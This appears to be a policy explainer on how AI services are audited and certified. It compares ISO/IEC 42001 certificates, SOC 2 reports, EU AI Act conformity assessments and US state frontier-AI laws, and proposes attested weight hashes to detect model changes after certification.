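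*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The pledge is voluntary, unlike the audits that some laws require, and there is no deadline for completing the audits. The deadline for the companies' minimum internal standards for safety controls is a month later, on 31 January, so auditors could start before there are many standards to audit against.

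### Why most readers have to take the report on trust

Suppose a hospital reads that an auditor "confirmed that the provider followed its release procedure". The hospital can check that the auditor signed the report, but it can't read the provider's decision records, question its engineers or look for documents that nobody showed the auditor. The report is still evidence, because the auditor is someone other than the provider and might have found that the provider hadn't followed the procedure. But the hospital can't repeat the check, so it can't independently verify the finding.

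Companies have good reasons for the secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators and has them share their evidence and conclusions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects redaction to be a political and commercial matter, and readers who see only the redacted version can't tell who is right.

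Even when an auditor publishes, readers have to take a lot on trust, as the OpenAI examination shows. Its main product was a 61-page internal report for OpenAI's staff, and the public got a shorter account. Readers have to trust the two examiners about the findings and OpenAI alone about the repairs. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, and METR had not evaluated that claim.

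Someone could at least check the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the good question of who audits the AI auditors, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body modelled on the PCAOB, which supervises the auditors of US public companies. The proposed body could inspect audits, withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and send a second auditor with the same access to repeat the work. They also propose giving the full report to the company's board and publishing a summary that states the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions, with the auditor's signed statement that the summary is fair.

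If the second auditor reached the same conclusion, the hospital would have a much better reason to believe it, but it would still be relying on two organisations whose evidence it can't see.

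## What do AI certificates and legal conformity checks establish?

A hospital choosing an AI service is more likely to see an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report or, in Europe, a CE mark than an auditor's full report, which it will seldom get to read. Some US states also require the largest AI developers to publish their safety rules. These documents and marks cover different things about a provider, but none was designed to identify the model currently answering the hospital's queries.

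| Instrument | Subject and yardstick | Assessor | Duration | What a reader may infer about today's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages AI, against the standard | A certification body | Three years, with yearly checks | The provider had working procedures when an auditor last looked |
| SOC 2 report | Controls over a service, against accountants' criteria | An accounting firm | No expiry date; covers a past day or period | The controls were suitable then and, in a Type 2 report, worked |
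| EU self-assessment | One high-risk system, against the AI Act | The provider | Until a substantial modification | The provider accepts legal responsibility for compliance |
| EU certificate | One high-risk system and the provider's quality management, against the AI Act | An approved outside body | Up to four or five years | The version that the body examined complied |
| California and New York frameworks | No outside assessment | None | Until the developer revises them | What the developer has promised |
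| Illinois audit, from 2028 | A large AI developer, under state law | An independent auditor | One year, until the next audit | An outsider has examined the developer fairly recently |

### A certificate for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation develops or uses AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and event logs. The organisation decides which apply and must justify leaving out the others.

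The standard sets no limit on how often a model may give harmful answers, so two companies with very different models can both hold the certificate. Anthropic has released several generations of Claude since it announced its certificate in January 2025, and the standard didn't require a new certificate for any of them. A company also chooses the scope of its certificate. The scope might include its chat product but leave out the interface that the hospital's software uses, so it is worth reading first.

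The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the documents and judges whether the organisation is ready. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the procedures. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate, which lasts three years. The certification body returns for a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year and repeats the full assessment before the certificate expires.

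ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, adds rules for AI, including what auditors need to know about AI. A certification body may not sell management-system consultancy, because it might then judge its own advice. It must tell anyone who asks whether a given certificate is valid. It may not let a client put the certification mark on a product in a way that suggests the product itself passed. These rules bind only bodies that choose to follow them, so a reader should also check that the certification body is accredited.

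### Why "SOC 2 certified" is a misnomer

In a SOC 2 engagement, an accountant examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The examination always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company describes its own system and controls, and the accountant gives an opinion on them.

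A Type 1 report covers a single day. The accountant judges whether the description is fair and whether the controls, if they worked, would meet the criteria. A Type 2 report covers a period, often six to 12 months, and the accountant also tests whether the controls worked throughout. If a provider's control is that a second engineer approves any change to logging, a Type 1 report can establish that the rule existed on 30 June. For a Type 2 report, the accountant would sample the changes made between January and June and check for approvals.

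That test relies on a sample. If the provider made 5,000 changes and 1% of them lacked approval, a random sample of 25 would have only about a 22% chance of including an unapproved change. A Type 2 report is still much better evidence than a Type 1 report, because a company can pass a Type 1 examination with a rule it wrote the day before.

A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion, not a certificate, although people often call a company "SOC 2 certified". A company still has a SOC 2 report if the opinion is qualified, meaning that the accountant found a significant problem, or even adverse. The report has no expiry date, but customers usually want a recent one. Companies often cover the months since the last report with a "bridge letter", which is only their own statement that nothing important has changed.

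A hospital should also check what the report excludes. Accountants may leave out a supplier's controls if they disclose this in the report. A company that builds a medical assistant on another company's model could therefore have a report that lists no problems but covers none of the servers that run the model. SOC 2 reports are for restricted use, and customers typically sign a confidentiality agreement to see one. The public can read only the shorter SOC 3 version, if the company commissions it, as Apple did for the system that provisions its Private Cloud Compute servers.

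### Which high-risk systems need an outsider in Europe

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines this as the process of demonstrating whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The requirements cover matters such as training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. An ordinary chat assistant is high-risk only if its provider intends it for a use that the Act classifies as high-risk.

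The law doesn't require an outside assessment for every high-risk system. When there is one, it is done by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for the work.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as recognising faces or emotions | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied official standards or specifications; then the provider may assess itself | 2 December 2027 |
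| The seven other areas in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, education and access to essential services | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |

For the seven areas in the middle row, providers follow a procedure "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to these areas.

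AI in a product is high-risk only if the law covering that product calls for third-party assessment. But some product laws let a manufacturer avoid the outside assessor by following harmonised (official European) standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that adding high-risk AI doesn't remove this option. A manufacturer that uses it must also follow standards or specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for the AI.

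Most of those standards don't exist yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have published one standard, on quality management. If the others aren't ready by December 2027, and the Commission hasn't issued specifications to replace them, every provider of high-risk biometric AI will need a notified body to assess its system. Providers of hiring tools will assess their own systems either way.

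### What the assessor does, and what the CE mark means

A provider that assesses itself under *Annex VI* must verify that its quality management meets the Act's rules, examine its technical documentation to see whether the system complies, and check that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation.

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body has considerably more power. It examines the provider's quality management and documentation, and where relevant gets full access to the training and test data. It can demand more tests from the provider, and must run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can see the model's weights only after a reasoned request, once all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It can therefore certify a system without seeing the weights. After certification, it audits the provider periodically and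 may test the system again.

Whichever route applies, the provider signs a declaration that the system meets the requirements, keeps the declaration for ten years and takes responsibility for compliance. It then adds the CE mark, which can be digital for an online service. Under the European Commission's *Article 48*, if a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. If a hiring tool's CE mark has no number, the tool's own provider has declared it compliant. The standards bodies call this a declaration, not certification, and no public authority has approved the tool.

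Providers must register most Annex III systems in an EU database and, according to the European Commission's *Annex 8*, supply copies of the declaration and any certificate. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control systems go into a section closed to the public, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers. Visitors to the public section can see that a provider has declared compliance, but not the technical file that would let them judge whether the declaration is correct.

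None of this is compulsory yet. The July amendment postponed the start of the rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to the dates in the table. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without any assessment. This gives its provider a reason to delay improvements, although few AI services go for long without a major change.

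### Published promises in California and New York, audits in Illinois

The three state laws regulate large developers of frontier AI, whatever their models are for. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires published frameworks, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

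Neither law requires an outsider to check whether a developer follows its framework. But publishing the framework does create evidence, because anyone can compare it with last year's version or with what the developer visibly does. SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about compliance. Both the comparisons and the prohibition help less when a commitment is as vague as those Stelling and colleagues found. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

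The incident reports are much less open. In California they go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised yearly summary, which should show roughly how often incidents happen but not at which companies.

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits could show whether developers do what they promise, which California's and New York's laws do not establish. How well they show this will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see, as the AI Assurance Levels show.

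### A new model the next day

A hypothetical company launches a service in Europe that judges customers' emotions from their voices on the phone. The service is biometric AI, and the company has used a notified body. By 10 January 2028 the company has its EU certificate, a new ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a Type 2 report for the second half of 2027, and on 11 January it switches to a cheaper model.

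The ISO certificate stays valid because it covers the company's procedures. Those procedures should include assessing a new model before using it, and an auditor could ask for that assessment. But the first surveillance audit may be almost a year away, and the auditor may sample other changes instead. Switching models doesn't affect the accuracy of the SOC 2 report, which covers a period that ended in December. The next report may cover the switch if the accountant selects it.

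The EU certificate is the only one of the three that depends on the model. The company should have told the notified body before making any change that could affect compliance. The body would then have decided whether the new model needed a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. A company that skips this step still has a certificate with years left on it, but for a system it no longer runs. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a system should count as new after a change that may affect its compliance, such as a new architecture. Systems that keep learning in use are an exception if the provider described the expected changes in the original assessment.

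A company that sold a hiring tool would decide for itself whether a change to the tool's model was substantial. If it decided the change was substantial, it would also carry out the new assessment. The company might do both honestly, but no outsider would have to agree before customers used the new model.

Few people outside the company would notice the switch. The CE mark would look the same. The notified body would find out if the company told it, or perhaps at its next audit. A regulator might learn of it from a complaint. A customer whose software checked an attested hash of the weights would detect the switch at the next connection, and one who ran statistical tests might eventually suspect it.

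The provider might not know that its model has changed if it rents the model from a supplier that updates it without notice. Annex VII partly covers this case by requiring the provider to also report relevant changes that it only discovers later. The amended Act requires a written agreement in which the supplier commits to giving the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. A sensible agreement would include advance notice of new versions.

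### Is certification worth having?

The best argument for certification is that most people can't check evidence themselves. A small clinic has nobody who can evaluate a chip's signed report or read a serving program's source code, and it would be wasteful for ten thousand clinics to try. A competent certification body can do the work once for all of them. It can also check practices that can't be verified with a hash, such as staff training.

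Certification also sets a minimum standard, which evidence alone doesn't do. If the clinic has a signed record that a model answered 3% of harmful requests, it still needs a standard to judge whether 3% is acceptable. Certification also makes someone responsible. A provider that signs an EU declaration can't later blame its customers for failing to inspect the system. If a notified body finds that a system no longer complies, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline.

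The most serious objection to certificates is that they can become outdated. Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, a certificate for an Annex III system can last four years. A service that changed its model every two months would run 24 models in that time. Surveillance and the duty to report changes help, but both depend heavily on the provider's honesty between visits.

Another limitation is that a certificate can cover process alone, and a company can follow an excellent procedure and still release a poor model. This matters less for some claims than for others. An audit of access controls is good evidence about whether employees can read customers' prompts, because that depends largely on process, but it provides almost no evidence of how the model responds to a suicidal patient.

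Auditors keep their working papers private, and notified bodies must keep what they learn confidential. A notified body that refuses a certificate must tell its supervising authority and the other notified bodies, which makes it harder for a provider to shop around for a lenient body, but the Act doesn't require it to tell the public. As with other inside audits, readers have to take the result largely on trust.

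A certificate is a reasonable minimum requirement when choosing a supplier, but it is weak evidence for any particular fact about the service on a particular day. A clinic that needs to know that nobody stores its prompts should also ask for evidence of that.

### Putting attested facts into a certificate

Attestations could fix some of these weaknesses without replacing the certificate. The simplest step would be to put hashes of the approved weights and configuration on the certificate. Annex VII already requires an EU certificate to include the data needed to identify the system and, where applicable, information that allows "control of the AI system while in use". It doesn't mention hashes, but they would serve both purposes. In the emotion-recognition example, a customer's software could then have compared the hash on Monday's certificate with the one the server attested on Tuesday,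 and warned the customer that the certificate didn't cover the new model.

Signed records could also improve the audit. An accountant who samples 25 of 5,000 changes will probably miss a 1% failure rate, but a program can check all 5,000 if each change left a signed record. The accountant would still need to look for unrecorded changes, perhaps by comparing the records with the hashes the servers attested over the same months. A certification body could monitor those hashes continuously and visit when one changed, instead of waiting for the next yearly audit.

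Most of the difficult decisions would remain with people. They would have to decide whether a new hash reflects a security fix or a substantial modification, and whether the software's remaining errors are acceptable for its use. Software that misjudges one caller in 20 might be tolerable for routing complaints but indefensible for deciding which emergency calls to answer first, even though the attested hash would be the same.
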